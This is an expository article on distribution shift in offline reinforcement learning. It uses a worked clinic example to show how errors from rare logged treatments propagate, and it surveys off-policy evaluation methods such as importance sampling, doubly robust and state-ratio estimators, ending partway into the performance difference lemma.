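# Distribution shift in offline reinforcement learning

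## How changing one decision changes the cases that later decisions meet

Offline reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a rule for making a sequence of decisions from a fixed record of past decisions and their results. The program cannot try anything out while it learns. Older papers call this batch reinforcement learning. It attracts interest mainly in fields where trial and error is expensive or dangerous. Levine, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give medicine as one example in their tutorial, *Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Hospitals cannot let a half-trained program choose treatments, but they hold the histories of many patients whom physicians have already treated.

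The main technical obstacle is distribution shift. Most machine learning methods assume that new cases come from the same source as the old ones. Offline reinforcement learning breaks that assumption by design, because a new rule can improve on the old one only if it chooses different actions. In a task with several steps, a different action at one step also changes which cases come up at the next. Levine and colleagues describe the learner's task as answering "what if" questions about courses of action that differ from those in the recorded data.

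### The terms of the problem

A state is the situation in which a decision must be made, such as a patient's condition or the position of a robot arm. An action is one of the options available in that state. Each action brings a reward, a number that scores the immediate result, and leads to a next state, often with some randomness. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state, or a probability for each action. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected total reward.

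The horizon is the number of decisions in a task. For tasks with no fixed end, researchers multiply a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is a little below 1. They then use 1/(1−γ) as the horizon, so γ = 0.99 corresponds to about 100 decisions.

A Q-function is an estimate of the total future reward from taking a given action in a given state and following a given policy afterwards. Once a learner has a Q-function, it can make the greedy choice, which is to take the action with the highest Q-value in each state. To obtain the Q-function in the first place, most methods rely on the Bellman backup, which updates the value of one decision from the reward received plus the estimated value of the next state. In Q-learning, the best-known method of this kind, the backup is

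Q(s, a) ← r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

where s is the state, a the action, r the reward and s′ the next state, and the maximum runs over the actions a′ available in s′. The right-hand side is the target of the update. Actor-critic methods differ in one respect: they keep the policy as a separate component, the actor, and train it to prefer actions that the Q-function, the critic, rates highly. Their target uses the actor's action in s′ instead of the maximum. Either way, each target contains another estimate, and researchers call this building of estimates on estimates bootstrapping.

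An online learner alternates between collecting experience with its current policy and using that experience to improve the policy. Some online methods, called off-policy methods, also reuse experience from earlier policies, but they keep adding new experience to the buffer where they store it. An offline learner has only the logged data, a fixed record of states, actions, rewards and next states. The behaviour policy is the rule that chose the recorded actions, and often nobody knows exactly what it was. The learned policy is the rule that the learner derives from the logged data and that is then deployed. Levine and colleagues point out that an off-policy method will run offline if its buffer is filled with logged data and it collects no new experience. It may still perform badly, as an example with two decisions shows.

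### A clinic with two decisions

An invented clinic has 1,000 patients on record. All arrive in the same condition and receive treatment A or B. Some then become stable and others severe. Stable patients have only one further treatment available, while severe patients receive treatment X or Y. The reward is 1 if a patient recovers and 0 otherwise, with no discounting, so a Q-value is a probability of recovery.

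| Decision | Treatment | Patients in the log | Result in the log | True rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stage 1 | A | 900 | 810 stable, 90 severe | 90% stable, 10% severe |
| Stage 1 | B | 100 | 20 stable, 80 severe | 20% stable, 80% severe |
| Stage 2, stable | the only treatment | 830 | 0.7 recover | 0.7 |
| Stage 2, severe | X | 165 | 0.5 recover | 0.5 |
| Stage 2, severe | Y | 5 | 4 of 5 recover, or 0.8 | 0.3 |

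Every frequency in the log matches the true value except the one for Y. The example also assumes that the physicians had no unrecorded reason for their choices, such as giving B to patients who looked weaker. Real hospital records rarely meet either condition, but assuming both here leaves only one error to trace.

Q-learning works from the end of the task to the beginning. In the severe state it compares X at 0.5 with Y at 0.8, picks Y, and values the state at 0.8. The stable state has the value 0.7. The backup then gives the two treatments at stage 1 these values:

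- A: 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.71
- B: 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.78

The greedy choice at stage 1 is therefore B, so the learned policy gives B to every patient and Y to all who become severe. Its true recovery rate is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38. Treatment A followed by X would have had a recovery rate of 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.68.

| Plan | Value estimated from the log | True value |
|---|---|---|
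| A, then X if severe | 0.68 | 0.68 |
| A, then Y if severe | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| B, then X if severe | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| B, then Y if severe | 0.78 | 0.38 |

The learned policy is the worst of the four possible plans. It also does much worse than the physicians' own mixture of treatments in the clinic's records, which has a true recovery rate of about 0.67. For every 1,000 patients, 300 fewer recover under the learned policy than under the best plan.

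*Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2019) proves that Q-learning on a fixed log converges to the optimal values for a world in which the log's frequencies are the true probabilities. The result applies when the learner stores a separate value for each state and action. In the world defined by the log, an action that never occurs in the log leads to an artificial end state whose reward is the learner's initial value estimate. In the example, Q-learning has correctly solved the problem of a clinic where Y cures 80% of severe patients.

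### The error travels back, and more patients meet it

The mistake at stage 1 comes entirely from five patients at the next stage. The log for stage 1 itself records hundreds of patients who received A and a hundred who received B, and the learner's figures for how often each treatment leads to the severe state are exact.

If the severe state has value v, treatment A is worth 0.63 + 0.1v and treatment B is worth 0.14 + 0.8v. B is worth more when v exceeds 0.7, which is the value of the stable state. B moves patients from the stable state to the severe one, so it is the better treatment only if severe patients do better than stable ones. A physician would find that absurd, but nothing in the Q-function rules it out. The Q-function gives the severe state a value of 0.8, so it ranks B above A.

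If three of the five patients on Y had recovered instead of four, the estimate for Y would have been 0.6. Q-learning would still have wrongly preferred Y to X, but A would have stayed ahead at stage 1, by 0.69 to 0.62. The true recovery rate would then have been 0.66, and the loss would have been 0.02 instead of 0.30.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a formula for how such errors pass back to earlier decisions. The error in a decision's value has two parts. The first comes from any mismatch between the recorded and true outcomes of that decision. The second is the average error at the states that follow, weighted by the true chance of reaching them. At stage 1 of the example, the first part is zero. The value of the severe state under Y is too high by 0.5, so the value of A is too high by 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 and that of B by 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.40. The error therefore favors B in the comparison, because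 B leads to the severe state more often.

The first decision, in turn, affects how many patients become severe. In the log, 170 of 1,000 patients (17%) became severe, while under the learned policy 80% do. The misjudgement of Y changes the first decision, and as a result nearly five times as many patients reach the point where the misjudgement does harm.

Replacing X with Y while keeping A at stage 1 would lower the overall chance of recovery by 0.02, because few patients would reach the choice between X and Y. Replacing A with B while keeping X would lower it by 0.14. The learned policy makes both changes and lowers it by 0.30, which is 0.14 more than the sum of the separate effects. The extra loss arises because the share of patients who become severe is 70 percentage points higher under B than under A, and each of these additional patients is 0.2 less likely to recover with Y than with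 X.

### Why the highest estimate is so often wrong

If the true recovery rate for Y is 0.3, the chance that at least four of five patients recover is only about 3%. But a greedy choice picks the highest estimate, and when there are many options, that estimate is likely to be high by chance. Suppose the clinic had tried thirty rare treatments on five severe patients each, all with the same true rate of 0.3. The chance that at least one treatment would show four or more recoveries is about 61%, and the greedy choice would then pick such a treatment.

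Decision theorists know this effect as the optimizer's curse. Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, stress that it does not depend on neural networks or on any other approximation. They prove a bound on the loss that results from choosing by estimates instead of true values. The bound is the sum of two terms:

- the smallest figure that any option gives when one adds its shortfall from the best option to the amount by which its estimate is too low
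- the largest overestimate of any option

In the clinic, both terms come from the plan "B, then Y". Its shortfall is 0.30 and its estimate is too high by 0.40, so the first term is 0.30 − 0.40 = −0.10. The second term is 0.40, so the sum is 0.30, exactly what the learned policy loses.

Overestimates and underestimates have very different consequences here. The first term is small if at least one good option has a fair estimate, but the second is small only if no option has a large overestimate, which is much harder to achieve. If none of the five patients on Y had recovered, the estimate for Y would have been 0 instead of the true 0.3. The learner would then have chosen X followed by A, which is the best plan, despite this error.

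### Where each shift acts

Two kinds of shift occur in the clinic. Action shift is the difference between the actions in the logged data and those the learned policy would choose in the same states. In the log, 97% of severe patients received X, whereas the learned policy gives all of them Y. State shift is the difference between the states in the logged data and those that occur when the learned policy is used. It is a change in the state distribution, meaning how often each state occurs under a given policy. In the clinic, action shift at the first decision causes state shift at the second, where the share of severe patients rises from 17% to 80%.

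In standard Q-learning and actor-critic methods, action shift corrupts the targets during training. Updating the value of A or B requires the value of the severe state under the action that the learned policy would take there. When that action is very rare in the log, the target is based on very little evidence. If the backup had instead used the mixture of X and Y that severe patients actually received, the value of the severe state would have been 0.51, the values of A and B would have been 0.68 and 0.55, and the learner would have stayed with A.

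*A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) states that the training objective can be relied on to be accurate only when the learned policy and the behaviour policy agree. A learner meant to improve on the behaviour policy must differ from it, so it cannot meet that condition. The estimated values of actions that are rare or absent in the data can then be wrong. Researchers call this extrapolation error, and it can become very large in deep neural networks.

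In longer tasks, the corruption can also compound. *SMAC* (2026) describes this loop in current methods. The policy picks an unseen action for the next state, the Q-function overestimates its value, the resulting target is too high, and training then pushes the policy further towards such actions.

State shift, by contrast, occurs only when the policy is deployed. Each backup uses a state and a next state that are both in the log. Training therefore never queries the Q-function at a state outside the data, as both Levine and colleagues and Kumar, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out. The figure of 80% severe patients played no part in training the policy, because the proportion reaches that level only after the clinic starts giving everyone B. *Personalization for Web-based Services using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2021)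 makes the same distinction for web services, with state shift occurring only in deployment and action shift occurring in both training and deployment.

This division holds for methods that back up values along logged transitions, but a method that first learns a simulator from the data and then runs the policy in it can produce unfamiliar states during training. Even without a simulator, the logged state distribution affects the quality of the fit. The clinic's learner keeps a separate number for each state and treatment, but a neural network shares its parameters among all states and fits the common ones best. Severe patients would carry 17% of the weight in the network's training, although the learned policy will rely on their estimated values when treating 80% of its patients. Fujimoto and colleagues list this training mismatch as a separate cause of error that can remain even when the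 data are sufficient.

A policy can also fail when its training targets are not corrupted. In the clinic, the original error doesn't come from a backup, since Y is the last treatment and its 0.8 is a plain average of five outcomes. Ostrovski, Castro and Dabney (2021), in *The Difficulty of Passive Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on Atari video games. They took a trained network, froze a copy of its policy to generate data, and kept training the network by regression on the total rewards that the frozen policy obtained, so no target contained an estimate. The values of typical actions stayed accurate, but some rarely taken actions received values that were too high, and the resulting policy played far worse than the one it had started from. Ostrovski and colleagues attribute the collapse to small errors that change the policy's behaviour and therefore the states it later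 meets. The learned policy thus creates its own test cases, unlike a model in ordinary supervised learning, where the test cases exist independently of it.

### Why new data correct over-optimism

Suppose the clinic's learner treats patients and updates its estimates as results come in, still beginning with B and Y. Four in five of its new patients become severe and receive Y, and they recover at the true rate of 0.3. After two such patients, the expected estimate for Y has fallen from 0.8 to 0.66, which is below the threshold of 0.7, so the learner returns to A at stage 1. It still chooses Y over X, but only one in ten patients now becomes severe, so it needs roughly sixty more patients before the estimate for Y falls below 0.5 and it switches to X. If the results run close to their averages, the learner loses about two recoveries by the time it makes that switch. The fixed policy loses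 300 recoveries for every 1,000 patients, for as long as the clinic uses it.

In *DisCor*, Kumar, Gupta and Levine (2020) call this process corrective feedback and define it using a task with a single decision. A learner that acts on its estimates chooses the actions it overrates, observes what they actually yield, and so collects the data that bring those estimates down. State shift even helps at first, because B sends so many patients into the severe state that the learner quickly encounters its own mistake. Fujimoto and colleagues add that an overestimate can be useful online because it leads the learner to explore actions it has little information about.

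Acting greedily does not correct estimates that are too low. If Y were an excellent treatment but the first five patients happened to do badly, a greedy learner would never give Y again and would never find out. Ostrovski and colleagues therefore distinguish acting on the estimates, which corrects values that are too high, from deliberate exploration, which corrects values that are too low. An offline learner can do neither, but only the inability to correct high values leads it to choose a bad action because of a false estimate.

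Even online, the correction can fail or be very slow when there are several decisions. In the clinic, more patients at stage 1 would not correct the comparison of A with B as long as the severe state kept its false value. The learner would first have to correct that value using the outcomes of Y. The *DisCor* paper illustrates this with a small tree of seven states, where rewards arrive only at the tips. Every trial passes through the root but ends at only one tip, so the learner often updates the root using tip values that it has seldom had a chance to correct. The states also share parameters, so a wrong update at one can spoil a correct value at another. Kumar, Gupta and Levine prove that in some tasks of this sort the number of rounds of backups grows exponentially with the depth of the tree, even when every transition is available for training. New data correct over-optimism reliably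 where the learner observes the true result of the overrated action, but less reliably where it observes only another estimate.

The offline learner cannot try Y on new patients, and however many times it goes through the five already on record, their average remains 0.8. *Pessimistic Auxiliary Policy for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still gives this lack of new state-action pairs and their rewards as the reason overestimation is hard to correct offline. A larger log from the same physicians would help, but slowly. They gave Y to five patients in every 1,000, so they would have to record another 1,600 patients to add eight on Y. The learned policy would give Y to eight of its first ten patients. If the physicians had never used Y, a larger log of their decisions would not help, whatever its size.

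According to Bista's textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), exploration can make online learning unsafe, while offline learning can be unsafe because it cannot check its extrapolations.

Ostrovski and colleagues measured how much first-hand experience a learner needs by training pairs of identical programs on Atari games. One program played, and the other learned from the same data in the same order without ever choosing a move. The passive program generally failed to learn adequately from data that were sufficient for its twin. The researchers then let the passive program play too, and mixed some of its own games into its training data. When its own games made up 10% to 20% of the data, the performance gap shrank substantially, and when they made up half, it disappeared.

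## Reweighting the logged data to match a new policy, 1980s to 2018

One response to distribution shift is to weight some logged patients more heavily than others, so that the log resembles one a new policy would have produced. The idea has a long history in medical statistics, where researchers in the 1980s were trying to estimate the effects of treatments given in sequence.

### Treatments given in sequence

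James Robins, a physician by training, took up this question in 1982. Richardson and Rotnitzky (2014), in *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins*, trace his interest partly to his own experience adjusting treatments as patients' conditions changed, and partly to the "healthy worker survivor effect". Workers who stay healthy also stay in the job, so they accumulate the most exposure to its hazards, which makes the hazards look harmless. In both cases, earlier exposure or treatment affects an intermediate variable, the person's health, which then affects later exposure or treatment.

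Severity is such a variable in the clinic example. B lowers the recovery rate from 0.68 to 0.55 if the physicians' later choices stay the same. But among both stable and severe patients, those who received A recover as often as those who received B, so an analyst who compares the two within each group will conclude that the first treatment makes no difference. An analyst who ignores severity will mistakenly conclude that X is harmful, because only severe patients receive it. Robins proved that the standard regression methods of the time could mislead whether or not the analyst adjusted for a variable of this kind.

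Robins's solution, published in 1986, was the g-formula. For two stages it reads

P(recovery under a₁, a₂) = Σ P(state | a₁) · P(recovery | a₁, state, a₂)

where the sum runs over the possible states after the first treatment. The estimated values of the four plans in the clinic come from this formula. It relies on two conditions. Among patients with the same recorded history, the choice of treatment must be unrelated to how they would respond, an assumption that statisticians call sequential ignorability or "no unmeasured confounders". The log must also contain patients who received the treatments in question. Robins, Hernan and Brumback (2000), in *Marginal Structural Models and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, introduced a related method that weights patients by the inverse of the probability of the treatment they received. Reinforcement learning uses almost the same weights.

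In *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, Murphy (2003) looked for the best plan instead of the value of a given one. A dynamic treatment regime is a list of decision rules, one for each stage, that assign treatments according to a patient's history. Reinforcement learning researchers would call it a policy. Murphy's example was Fast Track, a trial of a programme to prevent conduct disorders in children. Each semester a counsellor scored how well a family was functioning. Families that scored 8 or less received 16 home visits in the next semester, those that scored 9 to 16 received 8 visits, and the rest received 4. The staff had had little guidance in choosing these rules, and Murphy wanted a way to estimate better ones from data.

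Murphy's analysis uses backward induction, which finds the best last treatment for every history and then works back to the first stage, as Q-learning did in the clinic. Murphy considers only treatments that have a probability above zero in the data, since the data cannot show what any other treatment would do. This restriction would not have helped in the clinic, because it would not have ruled out Y, which the physicians gave to 1 in 34 severe patients.

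### When solving the last stage first goes wrong

Backward induction works because the best treatment for a patient with a given history does not depend on how many other patients share that history. But when one rule must serve patients with different histories, the best rule can depend on how common each history is. Suppose the clinic must choose a single stage-2 rule, P or R, for both stable and severe patients.

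| Recovery rate | Rule P | Rule R |
|---|---|---|
| Stable patients | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Severe patients | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| All patients, after A | 0.66 | 0.59 |
| All patients, after B | 0.38 | 0.52 |

The best plan is A followed by P. P is the better rule as long as fewer than a third of patients are severe. But backward induction chooses between P and R before it chooses the stage 1 treatment, so it relies on the share of severe patients in the log. With 17% severe, it correctly picks P for stage 2 and then A for stage 1. If the physicians had given B to 90% of patients instead of 10%, 73% would have become severe. Backward induction would then have picked R, by 0.53 to 0.41, and ended with A followed by R, which has a recovery rate of 0.59. Every recovery rate in this example is known exactly, so the error comes only from the difference between the logged mix of patients and the mix that the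 learner's own first decision will produce.

Sakaguchi (2021), in *Estimation of Optimal Dynamic Treatment Assignment Rules under Policy Constraints*, gives a three-stage example in which the loss is larger. Each stage must give everyone the same treatment, 0 or 1. If the last treatment is 1, the outcome is 1 when the first two are also 1, and 0 otherwise. If the last treatment is 0, the outcome is between 0.2 and 0.5. In an experiment that assigns treatments by coin flip, the outcome averages 0.35 when the last treatment is 0 and 0.25 when it is 1. Backward induction therefore chooses 0 for the last stage and produces a plan worth 0.5, although the best plan is worth 1. Sakaguchi shows that the method avoids this loss if, at every stage after the first, the permitted rules include one that assigns the best possible treatment for each history. Otherwise the analyst must optimize all stages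 together, which takes more computation.

This requires estimating the value of whole sequences of rules, which Sakaguchi does by reweighting people whose recorded treatments match the sequence. The resulting error bound contains a factor of one over the product of the smallest treatment probabilities at each stage. In the clinic, where B has probability 1/10 and Y 1/34, that factor is 340.

### Importance sampling and its variants

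Researchers in reinforcement learning call this task off-policy evaluation: estimating the value of one policy, the target policy, from data that another policy produced. The classic method is importance sampling. The probability of a trajectory, meaning a whole sequence of states and actions, is

p(s₁) · π(a₁|s₁) · T(s₂|s₁, a₁) · π(a₂|s₂) · …

where π is the policy and T gives the probabilities of the next state. Dividing this by the probability of the same trajectory under the behaviour policy π_b cancels p and T, because the patients and the diseases are the same under both policies. Only the policies' own probabilities remain. If ρₜ = π(aₜ|sₜ)/π_b(aₜ|sₜ) is the ratio at step t, the weight of the trajectory is the product ρ₁ρ₂…ρ_H. Multiplying each trajectory's total reward by its weight and averaging gives an estimate that is correct on average, and the analyst never needs to model the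 disease.

For the plan "B, then Y", patients who received A have weight 0. The 20 patients who became stable after B have weight 10 each. Of the 80 patients who became severe after B, about 1 in 34 then received Y. That is two or three people, each with weight 10 × 34 = 340, and together they account for about 80% of the total weight.

Four of the five patients on Y recovered. If two of the five had first received B, the estimate is 0.82 if both recovered and 0.48 if one did not. If three had, it is 1.16 if all three recovered, which is impossible for a recovery rate, and 0.82 if one did not. Over many such logs, the estimates would average 0.38, the true value, but with a standard error of 0.29. The 1,000 logged patients therefore give about as precise an estimate for this plan as three patients who actually follow it. The standard error is only 0.017 for "A, then X", which is close to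 what the physicians did.

Jiang and Li (2015), in *Doubly Robust Off-policy Value Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, describe how to get a guaranteed confidence interval from Hoeffding's inequality, which depends on the largest value a single trajectory can contribute. With a weight of 340, the 95% interval for "B, then Y" extends 14.6 in each direction, even though the quantity being estimated lies between 0 and 1. Jiang and Li note that such intervals are usually too pessimistic and that practitioners use normal approximations instead.

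Doina Precup and colleagues introduced two refinements in 2000. Per-decision importance sampling weights each reward only by the ratios up to that point, because later actions cannot affect an earlier reward. If the clinic also gave a reward for reaching the stable state, that reward would need a weight of 10 instead of 340. The weight on the reward for recovery would not change, because recovery comes at the end. Weighted importance sampling divides by the sum of the weights instead of the number of trajectories, so the estimate stays within the range of the recorded rewards. The four possible estimates for "B, then Y" become 0.55, 0.67, 0.93 and 0.95. All are still too high, because the patients on Y were lucky and reweighting cannot correct for that. Weighted importance sampling also introduces some bias, which shrinks as the data grow.

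Reweighting is much harder for long tasks. The ratios have a mean of 1 under the behaviour policy, but their squares have a larger mean, m. If the ratios at different steps are independent, the mean square of the whole weight after n steps is mⁿ. If the behaviour policy chooses between two actions by a fair coin flip and the target policy always takes the first, each ratio is either 2 or 0, so m = 2. After 10 decisions, on average one trajectory in 1,024 still matches the target policy, and it has weight 1,024. After 20 decisions, about one in a million still matches.

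### Adding a Q-function

The doubly robust estimator combines the weights with a Q-function. Jiang and Li extended it from single decisions to sequences:

V_DR(t) = V̂(sₜ) + ρₜ · [rₜ + γ · V_DR(t+1) − Q̂(sₜ, aₜ)]

Here Q̂ is an approximate Q-function for the target policy, and V̂ is its average over the actions that the policy would take. The estimator starts from the Q-function's prediction and uses the logged rewards only to correct the prediction's errors. If Q̂ is zero everywhere, the formula reduces to per-decision importance sampling. The estimator is called doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the ratios or the Q-function is right.

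In the clinic, the inflated Q-function predicts a value of 0.78 for "B, then Y". Suppose the same physicians supply a second log of 1,000 patients, in which those on Y recover at the true rate of 0.3. Their outcomes fall short of the Q-function's prediction for them by 0.5 on average, and they represent 80% of the target policy's patients, so the correction averages −0.40 and the estimate averages 0.38. The second log is needed because Jiang and Li require the correction to use data that was not used to produce the target policy or the Q-function. The prediction for Y came from the five patients on Y in the original log, so their outcomes cannot serve as an independent check on it.

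Here, even a perfect Q-function would reduce the standard error only from 0.29 to 0.24. According to Jiang and Li's variance formula, a good Q-function removes the noise that comes from the behaviour policy's choice of actions. The variance from random rewards and next states remains, multiplied by the squared weights. Jiang and Li also prove that when every history counts as a separate state, no unbiased estimator can have a lower variance than this one with a correct Q-function.

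Thomas and Brunskill (2016), in *Data-Efficient Off-Policy Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, gave up unbiasedness. The mean squared error of an estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias, so accepting a little bias can lower the error if it greatly reduces the variance. Their weighted doubly robust estimator normalizes the weights. With one trajectory it estimates the value of the behaviour policy, and as trajectories accumulate its average moves towards the value of the target policy. Their second estimator, MAGIC, blends the weighted doubly robust estimate with predictions from a learned model of the task, in proportions chosen to minimize the estimated error. In their simulations, MAGIC's error was often orders of magnitude lower than that of earlier methods. *More Robust Doubly Robust Off-policy Evaluation* (2018) instead fits the Q-function to minimize the variance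 of the final estimate.

### Weighting states instead of histories

All these estimators multiply ratios over time. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Breaking the Curse of Horizon*, avoid this by weighting individual states. Their example is a ring of states on which an agent steps clockwise or counterclockwise. Suppose the behaviour policy goes clockwise 80% of the time and the target policy goes counterclockwise 80% of the time. The product of the ratios has a mean square of 3.25 after one step and about 130,000 after ten. But by symmetry, each policy divides its time equally among the states. An analyst who knows this needs only the ratio for the current action, which is at most 4 however long the task is.

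In general the two policies visit states at different rates, and the weight for a logged decision is w(s) · π(a|s)/π_b(a|s), where w(s) = d_π(s)/d_b(s) compares how often each policy visits state s. The state distribution of the target policy satisfies a forward Bellman equation:

d_π(s′) = (1−γ) · d₀(s′) + γ · Σ d_π(s) · π(a|s) · T(s′|s, a)

The sum runs over all states s and actions a, and d₀ is the distribution of starting states. The equation carries probability from earlier states to later ones, the opposite direction to the ordinary Bellman backup of value.

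The ratio can be calculated from the clinic's log. Of the 170 severe patients, 90 arrived through A, with weight 0, and 80 through B, with weight 10. Their average weight is 800/170, or 4.7, which equals the ratio of the 80% of patients who become severe under the learned policy to the 17% in the log. The weight for a severe patient on Y is now 4.7 × 34 = 160, and it applies to all five patients on Y, including those who first received A. The standard error falls from 0.29 to 0.20. Pooling the patients this way is valid only if recovery depends on their present state and not on how they reached it. If B also weakened patients in a way the log did not record, the estimate would be biased.

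When there are many states, a log rarely contains two arrivals at the same state, so averaging over the arrivals at each state doesn't work. Liu and colleagues instead use test functions. For the correct w, the difference between the two sides of the forward equation averages to zero when multiplied by any function f of the next state. They choose f from a flexible class, such as neural networks, and search for the w that makes the largest such average as small as possible.

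Unlike their method, DualDICE, which Nachum and colleagues published in 2019, does not need the behaviour policy's probabilities. As Levine and colleagues explain, it starts from an optimization problem whose solution x(s, a) is the ratio for each state-action pair. One term is an average over the target policy's own visits, which the log does not contain. DualDICE therefore introduces a new function ν and replaces x(s, a) with ν(s, a) minus the discounted average of ν at the next state and action. In the term over the target policy's visits, successive values of ν then cancel, leaving only the value at the start, and the log does contain starting states.

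Both methods still need coverage, meaning that the log must contain the states the target policy would visit and the actions it would take. Liu and colleagues assume that the behaviour policy reaches every state. In the clinic, the factor of 34 for Y remains, and the ratio would be undefined if no physician had ever given Y. Levine and colleagues add that estimating ratios by repeated backups has the same problem with unfamiliar actions as estimating values does. Tang et al. (2019), in *Doubly Robust Bias Reduction in Infinite Horizon Off-Policy Estimation*, point out that errors in the estimated ratio can cause a large bias. They combine the estimated ratio with a value function so that the bias vanishes if either is correct.

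### Learning with state shift left uncorrected

Reweighting can also serve to improve a policy. A policy gradient method changes the policy's parameters in the direction that raises the expected reward. The exact gradient requires states drawn from the policy's own state distribution. In 2012 Degris and colleagues proposed an approximation that uses the logged states as they are:

average over logged (s, a) of [π(a|s)/π_b(a|s)] · ∇log π(a|s) · Q(s, a)

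The single ratio corrects action shift at the current decision but not state shift, so the method improves the policy for the states the behaviour policy visited. In exchange, it avoids long products of ratios.

The bias is harmless if the policy has separate parameters for every state. Each state's parameters then move towards the action with the highest Q-value, and the state distribution affects only how fast they move. The bias matters when states share parameters, as in the choice between P and R. Raising the probability of P helps stable patients by 0.1 and hurts severe patients by 0.2. With 17% severe, the net gradient is +0.049 and favors P. In the log where most patients had received B and 73% were severe, it is −0.119 and favors R, although P is better once the clinic switches to A. This is the same failure as in Sakaguchi's problem, and neural networks can fail this way because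 they share parameters across states. Levine and colleagues nevertheless report evidence that the bias is acceptable in practice, and many widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithms start from this approximation.

Islam, Teru and colleagues (2019), in *Off-Policy Policy Gradient Algorithms by Constraining the State Distribution Shift*, used simulated robots to test how state shift affects learning. They trained the learner only on experience that was at least a certain number of episodes old. The learner performed worse as the experience got older, which they attribute to state shift. However, older experience also differs in its actions, so the test does not separate state shift from action shift. Their remedy penalizes the difference between the state distributions of the current policy and the stored experience, but it estimates the current policy's distribution from fresh experience,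 which an offline learner does not have.

### Off-policy evaluation in 2025 and 2026

Earlier methods that estimate ratios with test functions need a class of functions rich enough to detect every relevant error. In *Fitted Occupancy-Ratio Evaluation without Bellman Completeness*, van der Laan and Kallus (2026) instead apply the forward equation repeatedly and fit the result after each step with an ordinary supervised learner, such as boosted trees. They measure the fit's error by relative entropy, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. The forward equation shrinks this error by at least the factor γ at every step, so they need only assume that the learner can represent the true ratio.

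By contrast, fitted Q-evaluation, which estimates a fixed policy's Q-function by repeated regression, usually needs Bellman completeness. This means that applying the Bellman backup to any function the learner can represent gives a function it can also represent.

Van der Laan and Kallus still require coverage, but they offer a fallback where it is missing. They count only the rewards that a policy collects before its first uncovered state and action, which gives a lower bound on the policy's value if rewards are never negative. If the clinic classed Y as uncovered, "B, then Y" would have a lower bound of 0.14 and "A, then Y" one of 0.63, while "A, then X" would keep its full 0.68. The clinic would then choose "A, then X", which is the best plan.

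*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends checking interval estimates before deployment and notes that evaluating a policy requires the data to cover only that policy's own path. In the clinic, a normal 95% interval is about ±0.03 around the estimate for "A, then X" and ±0.56 for "B, then Y". This check would block the learned policy but would not easily show that "A, then X" improves on the physicians' 0.67.

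Reweighting may not work with industrial logs. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) observes that most industrial controllers are deterministic. Whenever a new policy proposes a different action from the controller's, the importance weight is zero, and the log provides no information about the new action. *Evaluation-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2025) proposes training policies to be easy to evaluate. With a fixed evaluation method, a stricter limit on the evaluation error can lower the policy's performance, though training the evaluator together with the policy makes this drop smaller.

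The older estimators remain in use. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) reports four estimates for each policy, using a learned model, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and the weighted doubly robust estimator. It estimates the behaviour policy from the records and mixes in 5% uniformly random choice to keep the weights from becoming extreme. In the clinic, this would reduce the largest weight from 340 to about 157, but it would also bias weighted importance sampling, which would treat about 69% of the learned policy's patients as severe instead of 80%. Reporting several estimates can expose errors that affect only one method. It offers less protection against a misleading log, since in the clinic all four estimates would depend on the same five patients who received Y.

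## How errors grow with the number of decisions, 2002 to 2011

The clinic's learned policy falls 0.30 short of the best plan with only two decisions. Between 2002 and 2011, researchers worked out how fast such losses can grow as the number of decisions increases. Their work is based on an exact formula for the difference in value between two policies.

### The performance difference lemma

The advantage of an action is A_π(s, a) = Q_π(s, a) − V_π(s), where V_π(s) is the value of following policy π from state s onwards. It measures the gain from taking action a once and then returning to π. Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*, proved what researchers now call the performance difference lemma. For any two policies π and π′,

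J(π′) − J(π) = Σ γᵗ · E[A_π(sₜ, aₜ)]

where J is the expected total reward, the sum runs over all decisions t, and the states and actions are those that occur under π′.

To prove this, we follow π′ from the starting state s₀ and add γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ) to the reward at each step. In the discounted sum, the added terms cancel except for −V_π(s₀), which averages −J(π), so the expected total is J(π′) − J(π). Each step contributes rₜ + γV_π(sₜ₊₁) − V_π(sₜ), whose average, given the state and action, is the advantage of that action.

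The formula evaluates the old policy's advantages in the states that the new policy visits. In the clinic, the physicians' mixture of treatments has a true recovery rate of 0.665. If the physicians continue as before at stage 2, patients who start with B recover at a rate of 0.535, so B has an advantage of −0.130. Severe patients recover at a rate of 0.494 under the physicians' mixture and 0.3 under Y, so Y has an advantage of −0.194 for these patients.

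| Change | Cost on the logged states | Cost on the states the new policy creates |
|---|---|---|
| B for everyone at stage 1 | 0.130 | 0.130 |
| Y for all severe patients at stage 2 | 0.17 × 0.194 = 0.033 | 0.80 × 0.194 = 0.155 |
| Total | 0.163 | 0.285 |

The second total equals the true loss, a drop from 0.665 to 0.38. An analyst who knew every advantage exactly but averaged them over the logged patients would predict only slightly more than half of that loss.

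### Changing the policy in small steps

Kakade and Langford call this problem a measure mismatch. A learner can measure advantages in the states its current policy visits, but the gain from a new policy depends on the states the new policy will visit. A change that looks like an improvement can therefore be harmful.

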